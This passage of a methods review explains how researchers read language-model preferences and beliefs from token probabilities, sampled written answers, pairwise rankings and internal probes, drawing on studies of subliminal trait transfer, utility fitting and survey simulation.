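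This can reverse the result of a study. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, tested whether particular animals and numbers are linked inside a model. The study told the model that it loved an animal and scored each number as a continuation, then told it that it loved a number and scored the animal. If the two are linked, numbers that score high in one direction should score high in the other. Two small Qwen models use one token per digit, so numbers of one to three digits had one to three tokens.

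| Score, with all lengths pooled | Correlation, Qwen3-0.6B | Correlation, Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | −0.098 | −0.162 |
| Average per token | 0.097 | 0.233 |
| Average per token, standardized within each length | −0.049 | −0.032 |

Averaging produced a positive link, but it disappeared when Velmurugan compared only numbers of the same length. The apparent link came from differences between one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers as groups.

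Choosing candidates of equal length is safest. Where that isn't possible, researchers can measure how each candidate's whole-string probability changes with training. Comparing the probability of "snow leopard" before and after training removes most of the disadvantage of its length.

### Spelling variants and divided votes

Language models usually represent "owl", "Owl", "owls" and "owl" with a leading space as different tokens. When Tang and colleagues removed the names of ten animals from part of their training procedure, they had to remove 43 tokens. A researcher who scores a single spelling may miss most of the answer's probability, or mistake a change of capitalization for a change of preference. If the spellings count as one answer, the researcher should add their probabilities before taking the logarithm.

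A string can also be the beginning of a longer answer. The probability of "red" covers replies that continue as "red-orange" unless the score includes the token that ends the reply.

The candidate list creates a similar problem when answers overlap in meaning. Suppose the list above had poodle at 0.20, beagle at 0.20 and terrier at 0.10 in place of dog at 0.50. Before training, cat would then rank first, and owl would rank sixth of seven instead of fourth of five, even though the model's inclination towards dogs would be the same. A rank therefore depends on the list, so researchers should write the list before they see the scores.

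Some studies compromise by using a short list. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose a favourite among five animals and divided the probability of each answer by the total for all five. Three of the animals were targets of the experiment, and the other two, phoenix and penguin, were distractors. The researchers wanted a larger set so that a target would win only if the model clearly preferred it, and its score would not start too close to the maximum. As with two candidates, a change common to all five cancels out.

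### Thirty colours

Zhao and Zhong (2026) show in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* how much we can miss by scoring only the target answer or comparing it with a single rival. In a typical experiment, they told a "teacher" model that it loved a colour, such as emerald, and had it write lists of two-digit numbers. They then trained a "student", which started as a copy of the same model, on the lists without showing it the instruction. Finally, they asked the student for its favourite colour in ten wordings and scored 30 colour names as whole strings.

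Their basic measure is the log-probability gain, the logarithm of the ratio of a colour's probability after training to its probability before. In the owl example, the gains are 1.10 for owl and 1.25 for eagle. Sorting by gain puts eagle first and owl second, although dog and cat remain the most probable answers. Ranking by gain therefore identifies the answers that training promoted most, which may not be the answers the model is now most likely to give.

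In 678 of 900 cases (75.3%), some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. The cases came from 30 experimental conditions covering colours, animals and cities, with 30 teachers in each. In 508 cases, the answer that gained more came from the same group as the trait, such as another shade of red. One student learned from a teacher whose trait was a preference for vermilion. Compared with a control student, its log-probability rose by 10.89 for red, 6.21 for scarlet and only 0.16 for vermilion, which multiplied the probabilities by about 54,000, 500 and 1.2. A two-candidate test comparing vermilion with red would make it seem that the training had turned the student against vermilion. A test of vermilion alone would show almost no effect, although the lists had clearly carried some information about reddish colours.

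A poorly chosen rival could also produce false positives. Before training, blue was the model's usual answer among the 30 colours. At an early checkpoint, blue had lost probability in the students of 29 of the 30 teachers, while most other colours had gained. Almost any colour would therefore have gained on blue, whichever colour the teacher preferred. To correct for this, Zhao and Zhong subtract each answer's average change across all teachers, and each teacher's average effect across all answers, before looking for patterns.

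A candidate can also have a high share but a very low raw probability. Blue's share among the 30 candidates was 88.5%, but its average raw probability was 0.0002, so the model almost never began its reply with the exact string "blue". It may have written "Blue" or started with a full sentence. The 88.5% only compares "blue" with other strings that the model also rarely produced.

Zhao and Zhong then trained 100 more students, each from a teacher that loved two colours. In 50 pairs the colours were "aligned", meaning that the two instructions shifted the model's activations in similar directions. In the other 50 they were "opposed". Zhao and Zhong specified the mean target rank as their endpoint in advance. To calculate it, they ordered all 30 colours by gain over a control student, whose teacher loved "two colors" without naming them, and averaged the positions of the two target colours.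 The mean target rank was 6.27 for aligned pairs and 7.51 for opposed pairs. Two colours placed at random would average 15.5, so students in both groups had picked up a good deal of their teachers' preferences.

The difference between the groups is harder to interpret. Zhao and Zhong trained each pair only once and report no significance test. The mean gains were nearly equal, at 1.74 and 1.67, but the samples contained different colours. When they gave each colour equal weight, the groups were further apart in both rank (5.95 and 9.86) and gain (2.19 and 0.52). The groups differed more clearly in the gap between the two targets' gains, which was 3.05 for aligned pairs and 5.38 for opposed ones. The main text presents this exploratory result, while the prespecified rank appears only in an appendix. Neither the rank nor the gain measures how often a student would name its teacher's colours.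 An answer whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million gains 6.9 and could easily rank first, but users would almost never see it.

### Two animals and paired runs

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a much weaker effect and used the margin to measure it. Their student models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or numbers. A judge model with a preference for a particular animal scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text, and training made the students more likely to write high-scoring lists. The students saw no text from the judge, so its preference could influence them only through the lists' relative scores.

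The margin was the log-probability of one animal's name minus that of another's, averaged over 40 items about favourite animals. This cancels any change that affects both names equally. However, training can also favour one of the names for reasons that have nothing to do with the judge's animal, for example because the student's writing becomes more typical and less varied. Kim and Choi therefore trained students in pairs. Both students in a pair started from the same weights and used the same prompts, but their judges loved different animals. The measure of transfer, *S*, is half the difference between the changes in their margins:

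*S* = ½ × (change under the first judge − change under the second judge)

One of their comparisons, between sloths and lemurs, shows why this was necessary. Over eight pairs of runs, the margin of sloth over lemur fell by an average of 0.59 when the judge loved sloths and 0.77 when the judge loved lemurs. Most of the movement came from training itself, and the judge's love of sloths reduced the fall. Half the difference between the two falls is 0.089, in the direction of the judge's preference. With only the runs where the judge loved sloths, the judge would have seemed to push the student away from them. Across the experiments, the movement that the two students shared varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the part that depended on the judge.

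The design had 48 cells, one for each combination of student, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals. Two dropped out because the student wrote too few valid lists. Of the remaining 46, Kim and Choi found transfer in 18, always in the judge's direction. Seventeen pass at a false-discovery rate of 5%, a threshold meant to keep false positives to 5% of reported findings on average. The other narrowly misses it, at 5.6%. A stricter correction, which allows for any dependence between the cells, leaves 10 at a 10% rate. In the two cells where the researchers removed only the part of the score on which the judges differed, the transfer disappeared, which supports the interpretation of *S*.

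The effects are small. At *S* = 0.035, the two students' margins differ by twice that, or 0.07. Since *e*^0.07 is about 1.07, the odds of one name against the other are 7% higher in one student than in its twin. If one student is evenly split between sloth and lemur, the other chooses sloth 51.7% of the time. If one chooses it 5% of the time, the other does so 5.3% of the time. Even in the evenly split case, and assuming that the margin carries over fully to written answers, it would take roughly 13,000 sampled answers from each student to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

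As this would suggest, sampled choices mostly did not move. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 cells. In two of them, choices shifted towards the judge's animal by less than one percentage point on the same half-difference scale, but neither shift was significant after correction for the number of tests. One of these two cells was not among the 18 with transfer.

Sample size is only part of the explanation, because spelling also mattered. The sloth–lemur cell had twice the transfer of a cell with warblers and slugs, yet its sampled choices didn't change. When the researchers computed the margin separately for different forms of the names, the effect appeared in the capitalized singular, which the model uses in direct answers, for warbler but not for sloth. The margin for lowercase "sloth" had moved in the opposite direction.

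The margin also hid a large change shared by the two answers. In 25 cells, the two animals had together become so much less likely as answers to open questions, by more than a third on average, that Kim and Choi declined to interpret those answers. They noticed the drop because they tracked the average log-probability of the two names as well as the difference. Any study that reports a margin could do the same without extra measurements.

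A rank among 30 animals would probably not have shown this effect, because a 7% change in odds seldom moves one name past another. The paired margin is the right choice for detecting such a small effect. It supports the claim that the judge's animal influenced the student, but not that the student came to love sloths, because *S* would be the same whether the first student moved towards sloths or the second moved towards lemurs.

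### Rankings built from pairs

All the readouts so far take their probabilities from one open question, but researchers can also build a ranking from many forced choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* for 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They presented two outcomes as options A and B, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only the letter as a reply. They asked about each pair in both orders and pooled the counts, so a model that always answers A is scored as indifferent between the two outcomes.

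With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs. To avoid asking about all of them, the researchers used a procedure that repeatedly picks the pairs likely to be most informative. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which places every outcome on a single scale of utility. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and every comparison works as if the model drew a random utility for each outcome from a bell curve and chose the higher one. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is:

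*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, another S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Suppose that eagle has an average utility of 2, owl 1 and dog 0, all with a variance of 1. Then eagle beats owl 76% of the time, and owl beats dog equally often. The model predicts that eagle will beat dog 92% of the time, which the researcher can check. The Bradley–Terry model, a common alternative, uses the logistic curve instead, with the difference between two scores as the margin. It would predict 91% from the same two results.

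Only differences between utilities have meaning. Adding 10 to every utility changes no prediction, so a utility of zero doesn't mean the model is neutral about that outcome.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more decisive and more consistent. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. This is strong evidence that the answers have an order, because the models answered each comparison separately. Margins computed from one list of probabilities can never form a cycle, since owl's margin over dog always equals its margin over cat plus cat's margin over dog.

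### One scale or several orderings

Choices can contain few cycles and still not fit a single scale. Choices that fit a single scale with the same amount of noise for every item must also satisfy a stronger condition, strong stochastic transitivity. If eagle usually beats owl and owl usually beats dog, eagle's win rate over dog must be at least as high as the larger of the other two rates. Suppose eagle beats owl 76% of the time, owl beats dog 76% of the time, and eagle beats dog 60% of the time. These results contain no cycle, but they break the condition because 60% is lower than 76%.

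In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested the rule on seven open-weight models. The models compared every pair among 50 jokes, 50 people in a moral dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, 50 cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the average shortfall from the rule was larger than a single noisy ordering would produce by chance. The shortfalls remained too large with the wording and order of the options held fixed, so changes in wording and order can't be the whole cause.

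This result doesn't refute the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because that model allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose items A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for A and B and 5 for C. A beats B 92% of the time but beats C only 65% of the time, which breaks the rule even though all three items are on a single scale. Such a scale cannot produce a true cycle, because the item with the higher average wins more than half the time in every pair. Chawla and colleagues report a cycle from GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Counting only cycles would be a better test of scales with unequal noise.

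Their own explanation is that a model's answers mix several rankings, each of them consistent. Suppose a third of the answers follow the ranking owl > dog > cat, a third follow dog > cat > owl, and a third follow cat > owl > dog. Owl then beats dog, dog beats cat, and cat beats owl, each in two thirds of comparisons, so the totals form a cycle even though every answer comes from a consistent ranking.

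To look for such mixtures, they extended the Bradley–Terry model. For each comparison, the extended model first picks an ordering at random, with fixed weights. It then either chooses between the options at random or applies that ordering's scores:

*P*(*i* over *j*) = α/2 + (1 − α) × logistic(θ*i* − θ*j*)

Here θ is an item's score in that ordering and α is the chance of a random pick. Chawla and colleagues report that this mixture predicts held-out choices better than a single Bradley–Terry ordering. The effective number of orderings, which counts low-weight orderings less, ranged from 1.0 to 4.9. On the moral dilemmas, it was 3.9 for GPT-OSS 20B and 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B.

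These numbers don't measure how many sets of values a model has. OLMo 3 7B needed more orderings for city populations (4.9) than for jokes (3.5), although the cities have only one correct order. For factual questions, the orderings may be different ways of guessing, and the same could be true of some orderings in the moral task. The largest counts are the least certain, because the method worked well on simulated data with up to four orderings but less well with five. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the method found a single ordering even though the choices departed significantly from the rule. Something other than a mixture of orderings must explain those departures, such as a model judging different pairs by different features.

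The disagreement with Mazeika and colleagues is smaller than it seems, because choices can form very few cycles and still break the stronger rule often, and because the two studies used different models and items. A fitted scale can summarize most comparisons well and still be wrong about a particular pair. A paper that claims a model values one outcome above another should therefore report how often the model chose the first over the second in direct comparisons, next to the rate that the scale predicts.

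## Scoring token probabilities or reading written answers

Researchers can compute a share or a margin from token probabilities without the model writing either answer, but users see only what it writes. A model that puts more probability on "owls" than on "dogs" as its next token may still write "I don't have a favourite", or reason for a paragraph and then pick dogs.

### Five procedures

First-token scoring compares the probabilities the model assigns to "owls" and "dogs", or to the letters that stand for them, as the first token of its reply. In a common variant, the researcher starts the reply with a stem such as "My answer is" and scores the next token.

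Researchers can score a whole answer string by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, which also works for models that can't answer by letter. *From Retrieval to Weights* fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on the web reading of each of 150 people. On control questions, these models performed at chance (25%) when scored by option letter but got 70% to 72% right when scored by option text. Some strings are likely after almost any prompt, so researchers often subtract a string's log-probability after a neutral prompt from its log-probability after the question. In the same study, fine-tuning seemed to raise the models' agreement with their own person's answers by 5 percentage points under a per-token average, but after this correction the change was −0.8 points and not significant.

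To read written answers, the researcher lets the model reply, usually many times, and uses a coding rule, or parser, to extract a choice from each reply.

When the model reasons in writing before it answers, the researcher can either parse the final answer or stop the reply just before it and score the candidate answers there. That score depends on the reasoning the model happened to write, so the researcher needs several samples of reasoning for a stable estimate.

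To get a stated probability, the researcher asks the model a question such as "How likely are you to choose owls over dogs, from 0 to 100?" and parses the number from the reply.

Scoring requires token probabilities, which many providers hide. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, reports that OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o, but that none were available for Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 or the reasoning models it tested. Twenty tokens are usually enough to compare two option letters, but not to rank 30 colours. The last three procedures work with any provider, except that scoring the candidates after the reasoning still requires token probabilities.

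Repeated sampling can replace scoring token probabilities if the effect is large enough. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between financial portfolios. They read the logits of the seven open models and estimated the closed models' preferences mainly from repeated choices. With 100 replies, an estimated share near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Sampling is less useful for measuring rare answers, because an answer with a probability of 0.001 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 replies.

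### When the first token isn't the answer

A reply may begin with "Sure" or "As an AI model" and name an option later or not at all. It can also begin with an option letter that isn't meant as the answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", which a first-token readout would count as option A.

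A high first-token probability may also reflect how the model usually phrases its answers. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B put nearly all its probability on one opening token when solving maths problems. When the researchers forced it to start with any of the other top 20 tokens, it was still correct almost as often.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often a model's most probable first token disagrees with its written answer. They put 414 opinion-survey questions to six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, with the options in ten different orders. The most probable letter differed from the written choice in 66.2% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals explained much, but not all, of the disagreement. Telling the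 models to start with a single letter reduced the disagreement in five of the six models but did not eliminate it. Adding an example that ended in "Answer: C" to the prompt usually increased it. With this example, C was the most probable first letter for the largest Llama 2 about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the single-letter instruction, while the model's written answers were more evenly spread.

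The readout also changed scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions. The smallest Llama 2 model scored 41.0% when graded on its written answers and 34.9% when graded on its first-token probabilities. On one subject, moral scenarios, the first-token score was much higher because all of the model's written responses were refusals.

In a second paper, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested how stable MMLU answers were when the order of the options changed. They measured stability by entropy, which is 0 bits if the model always gives the same answer and 2 bits if it spreads its answers evenly over four options.

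| Model | First token and text disagree | Entropy, first token | Entropy, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

The written answers were more stable than the first-token probabilities in every model except Mistral, which usually began with the option letter as instructed. Llama 2 tended to begin with a space and Gemma with "Answer:", so the researchers also scored a later token. This improved stability slightly, but the written answers were still more stable.

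However, stable answers aren't necessarily accurate, since a model that refuses every time is perfectly consistent. In the earlier survey experiment, the smallest Llama 2 refused to answer about half the questions, which may be one reason its written answers looked so stable.

### Newer models and survey answers

First-token scoring has also done badly on newer models. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight procedures on ten open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. The models read a description of a real survey respondent and predicted that person's vote or attitudes, for a total of 32 million simulated answers. The study also reversed the options and replaced their full text with letters, then used Fleiss's kappa to measure how consistent the predictions were. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by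 chance.

For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, kappa was 0.27 with first-token scoring, 0.74 when the models wrote an answer in a fixed format that allowed only valid options, and 0.76 when they wrote freely and then classified their own text. The fixed format also predicted individual votes better in all three election surveys, but its advantage in the fourth survey, on social attitudes, was small and not significant. Having the models reason before answering did not consistently improve results.

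Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities to simulate surveys. However, token probabilities did worse partly because the study counted invalid answers as wrong. The study also judged readouts by how closely their results matched people's answers, and the readout that best imitates a German voter may not be the one that best measures a model's own opinions.

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing only the probabilities of the allowed replies can hide the fact that a model is answering a different question. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked how many of 100 readers, given only a short note about the passage, would answer correctly, and allowed the replies 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Qwen3 models answered the quoted question first. In one case, the letter A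 had a probability of almost 1, while the five numbers together had about five trillionths. Dividing each number's probability by their sum still produced a normal-looking forecast.

Guo and colleagues evaluated the forecasts by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the event happened gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case in which it didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The forecasts had an average AUC of 0.49 across three Qwen3 models. Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the average to 0.62, but the forecasts still had a slightly larger squared error than a constant forecast of 50%.

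Guo and colleagues recommend checking the option mass, the total probability of the options' first tokens at the position being scored. Ending the prompt with an answer stem often raises it. Buchanan and Foster used "I choose Option", and most of their open models then put over 99% of their probability on the offered letters, although Llama 3.1 70B put only 76% there. The options also need different first tokens. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, adding a space before each option raised the option mass from 0.00001 to 0.99, but only because all five options then began with the same space token.

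A low option mass doesn't always make a score useless. In another test, the words "True" and "False" typically held less than a ten-millionth of the probability, yet comparing their probabilities separated a model's correct trivia answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.86. Guo and colleagues knew which answers were correct, so they could tell which scores were useful. Studies of preferences usually have no answer key, so they have more reason to avoid scores with a low option mass.

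### Scoring before or after reasoning

In *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026) tested three readouts on models that predict shoppers' behaviour, such as whether a customer will redeem a coupon, keeping the model and the facts about the customer the same. For the scored readout, they asked for YES or NO and computed YES's share of the two answers' combined probability at the first token. The generated readout was also a score, because they computed the same share after the model had written two to four sentences of reasoning in the customer's voice. For the third readout, the model stated a probability from 0 to 100 before giving any verdict.

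The scored readout ranked customers better in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. The paper reports gains of 1.5 to 14.5 AUC points, where a point is 0.01, though one of the 12 gains was 1.4 points. That gain was for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose token probabilities are hidden, so the researchers compared a number written before the prose with one written after it. In the most extreme case, the generated readout put all 380 customers in the same category, while the scored readout reached an AUC of 0.766 with the same model.

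The exception was a base model with no training on customer behaviour, which ranked grocery customers 2.2 points better after reasoning. This may be noise, because the same model did better without reasoning on two other tasks. Kraisingkorn and colleagues report that a result of 12 out of 13 would be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.003). Their test treats the combinations as independent, but the combinations share a handful of models and four sets of customers, so the p-value overstates the evidence.

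Reasoning first seems to have made the models rely less on the most useful fact, customers' past redemption rates. In the model trained to write rationales, the correlation between its predictions and those rates fell from 0.72 to 0.31 when it reasoned first, and only 17% of its rationales mentioned the rates. In a separate check, inserting an empty reasoning block barely changed the ranking, so the content of the reasoning was probably responsible.

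All three researchers work for the company Amity Group, and they studied customer models of a kind they had helped develop. Some of the data is proprietary, though two of the four tasks use public data and models. The larger problem for this report is that there is no record of what a model prefers, as there is of whether a customer redeemed a coupon. The experiment shows that the scored readout kept more information about customers, but if a model normally reasons before it chooses, its choice after reasoning may be the preference that matters.

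### Stated probabilities

A readout can rank cases well and still give probabilities that are far too high or too low. The Brier score, which captures this error, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Kraisingkorn and colleagues report these results for one model on grocery coupons, where 19.9% of customers acted.

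| Readout | AUC | Brier score | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored | 0.697 | 0.469 | 0.759 |
| Scored after reasoning | 0.682 | 0.219 | 0.213 |
| Stated | 0.689 | 0.149 | 0.222 |

Predicting 19.9% for every customer would give a Brier score of 0.159, so only the stated probabilities beat this baseline, and only narrowly. The scored readout ranked customers in nearly the same order but overestimated the share who would act by 56 percentage points, so a yes-or-no cutoff at 50% would have produced many false positives.

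Stated probabilities weren't always better. For a model whose scored probabilities were already accurate, using stated probabilities instead lowered the AUC by 4.6 points and didn't improve the Brier score. The fine-tuned models also gave nearly the same number every time they were asked how many customers a shop would lose by withdrawing a product, a quantity absent from their training.

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) argues on theoretical grounds that token probabilities should not be used as probabilities of events. A model trained to give good responses needs a different output distribution from one trained to estimate how likely events are. For example, if a model judges rain 70% likely and must say in one word whether it will rain, the best answer is always "yes", so the ideal probability of that token is close to 1.

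The evidence is mixed. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) cites a study of health questions in which token probabilities were more accurate than the probabilities models stated, especially in smaller models. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) relies on work by Hu and Levy, who found that models' judgements about language differ systematically from their token probabilities. For preferences, a stated probability is a model's prediction of its own choice, which researchers can check by giving the model the same choice many times.

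### Parsing, refusals and cut-off replies

The accuracy of results from written answers depends on the parser. In *My Answer is C*, a text-matching rule agreed with human labels on only 55% of replies. A small model agreed on 35% when given no examples, 96% after fine-tuning on 80 labelled replies, and 99% after fine-tuning on 1,000. A study should therefore report how often its parser agrees with human labels on a sample of the study's own replies.

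Replies without a usable answer are a separate problem. Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose between owls and dogs 100 times before training and 100 times after.

| | Owls | Dogs | Refused or cut off | Owls among valid answers | Owls among all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 20 | 40 | 67% | 40% |
| After | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50% | 40% |

If the researcher drops the missing answers, the preference for owls seems to have disappeared after training. But the model names owls exactly as often as before, and now names dogs in some cases where it used to give no answer. Before training, the share of owls could have been anywhere from 40% to 80% if every reply had contained a choice. Reporting the counts for owls, dogs and missing answers shows both the change and this uncertainty.

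Many studies drop such replies. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) discards every first token other than "yes" or "no", and notes that the others usually occur when a model avoids answering. Ahnert and colleagues counted invalid answers as errors when measuring accuracy for individuals, but in other analyses they left out any configuration with more than 10% invalid answers.

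A limit on reply length also removes answers selectively, because it cuts off the longest replies and a model may write more when a choice is difficult or it is about to decline. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) allowed up to 8,192 tokens per reply and used an extraction prompt that returned "none" if no answer was found. Researchers who do the same can also record whether each reply hit the limit, to distinguish cut-off answers from refusals.

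The same difficulty affects ratings built from many comparisons. In one experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were asked to choose between two tasks at a time from a set of 12, which included writing a poem, designing a deadly virus and doing nothing. In the free-form version, the models could write up to 1,000 tokens, and another model extracted their choice, if there was one. In the structured version, the output format allowed only the two tasks as answers. A Bradley–Terry model turned the choices into ratings, with "do nothing" set to zero.

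Each task's rating had the same sign in both formats, but its size often differed, sometimes by more than the confidence intervals could explain. In free text, both models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks, so the ratings of those tasks rested on fewer comparisons. In the structured format, the same pairs produced a win for one of the tasks. The free-text format also let the models reason and used a second model to parse their answers, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most.

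The sizes of such ratings are unreliable anyway. If no harmful task ever beats a harmless one, the Bradley–Terry model can fit the choices with any large enough gap between the two groups, so a few unusual answers can determine the size of the gap. Claims about which tasks a model prefers to doing nothing are safer here than claims about how strongly it prefers them.

### Matching the readout to the claim

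To support a claim about what a deployed model will say, researchers should read its written answers under the conditions users get, including the same reasoning mode. They should report the main result as a share of all replies, including refusals. A first-token score can replace the written answers only if the researchers have shown that the two agree for that model and prompt.

A scored margin is usually better for testing a claim about a small shift, because sampling can require thousands of replies, as in the experiment with sloths and lemurs. Detecting even a rise from 50% to 60% with 80% power takes about 390 replies from each model. The researcher should use the same answer stem before and after training and report the option mass both times, because a drop shared by both answers doesn't change the margin. When a provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, a study with a few hundred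 replies per model can't rule out a shift of two percentage points.

Scoring has less of an advantage over reading the answer once a model has reasoned. In the customer model trained to write rationales, 87% of the probabilities after reasoning were below 0.02 or above 0.98, so each score gave little more information than the written verdict. To detect a small shift in such a model, researchers need many samples of its reasoning, whether they score the final answer or read it.

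## Reading beliefs from a model's internal states

Written answers and token probabilities both come from the end of a model's computation. Researchers who run a model on their own machines can also read its earlier stages. The model processes text in layers, each of which uses the previous layer's activations to compute a new list of activations for every token. The last layer's activations determine the logits. A model that answers YES to every question may still compute something different when the correct answer is NO, and its activations could show this difference.

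### Probes and lenses

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies the logistic function:

probability of "true" = logistic(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*)

Suppose a layer had only two activations, 2 and −1, and the probe had weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1. The sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82. To find the weights, researchers collect activations for statements they have labelled true or false and fit the formula to those labels.

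A probe with two labels produces a score for any input. If researchers train one to separate texts by owl lovers from texts by dog lovers, it will also give a cake recipe a score between "owl" and "dog". The score doesn't show that the model represents anything about either animal while processing the recipe.

The logit lens needs no labels or training. It takes an intermediate layer's activations and converts them to logits the way the model normally converts the last layer's. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the result as what the model would predict if it had to answer at that layer. The logits rank every token in the vocabulary, so an answer can come first even if nobody thought to look for it. For example, when a model names the currency of the country where Mount Fuji is, "Japan" might rank high in a middle layer before "yen" overtakes it in a later one.

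But the list contains only tokens. If the researcher has labelled examples, a probe can look for a property that no single token expresses, such as whether an argument is valid. *PatchLens* also warns that information the model uses later may not appear near the top of the list.

Researchers can restrict a lens to two candidates. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) computed the probabilities of only "yes" and "no" at each layer, adding up spelling variants and, for Qwen models, the Chinese equivalents. Like the two-candidate share, this comparison doesn't show whether both words rank far down the full list. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) uses two readouts that take the whole vocabulary into account: the average probability of the target token and how often that token ranks first.

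The logit lens works poorly in early and middle layers because training doesn't prepare their activations for the final step. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) therefore used it only on the last ten layers. The tuned lens (2023) adds a learned translation for each layer, as *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) explains.

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes several newer methods. J-Lens measures how small changes in an intermediate layer affect the last one, then averages these effects over many prompts and positions to translate the intermediate layer into the last layer's terms. It has revealed intermediate steps of reasoning that did not appear in models' answers. R-Lens computes the effects differently to improve readings from early layers. Because J-Lens ranks individual tokens, it can miss a concept that takes several words to express. Concept Lens uses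 the token list and the input text to propose concepts, while MC-Lens represents each concept by a set of directions in the vocabulary. Grouping tokens in this way again requires choosing which ones belong together, much like choosing which spellings of "owl" to count.

### A model that always answers YES

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) traced where a correct judgement is lost between a model's activations and its answer. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The 600 arguments covered 30 logical structures in 20 topics each. They presented each argument twice, once with a valid conclusion and once with an invalid one that differed by a single change in meaning, such as a negation. The model answered YES on all 1,200 trials, so its accuracy was 50%.

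A linear probe on layer 18 separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUC of 0.964. The researchers trained it on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. But the model's own margin of YES over NO had an AUC of 0.887 without any training, so most of the information had reached the output. It didn't affect the answers because the margin was positive on every trial, which made the answer YES whether or not the conclusion was valid.

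The table shows how this works with four fictional margins. The cutoff of 2.93 is the one that Villuri and colleagues estimated.

| Conclusion | Margin | YES's two-candidate share | Answer with cutoff at 0 | Answer with cutoff at 2.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 3.6 | 0.97 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 3.1 | 0.96 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 2.7 | 0.94 | YES | NO |
| Invalid | 2.2 | 0.90 | YES | NO |

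The average margin in the experiment was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, a distance Villuri and colleagues call the threshold offset. They corrected it by fitting a single cutoff on 29 structures and applying it to the thirtieth, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. With this cutoff, the answer counts as YES only when YES is at least about 19 times as probable as NO. The AUC stays at 0.887 because moving the cutoff doesn't change the order of the margins.

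Using the median margin as the cutoff also gave 81.0%. This requires no labelled examples, but researchers must know that half the conclusions are valid. They have no equivalent knowledge when measuring preferences. If a model's margin for owls over dogs is positive in every wording, the offset may come from a habit in how the model answers or from a preference for owls, and centring the margins on zero would remove it in either case.

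Estimating the offset from prompts without real content didn't work well either. It raised accuracy only to 55.9%, and the estimate moved by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder text. Researchers who subtract a score from a neutral prompt should therefore try several neutral prompts.

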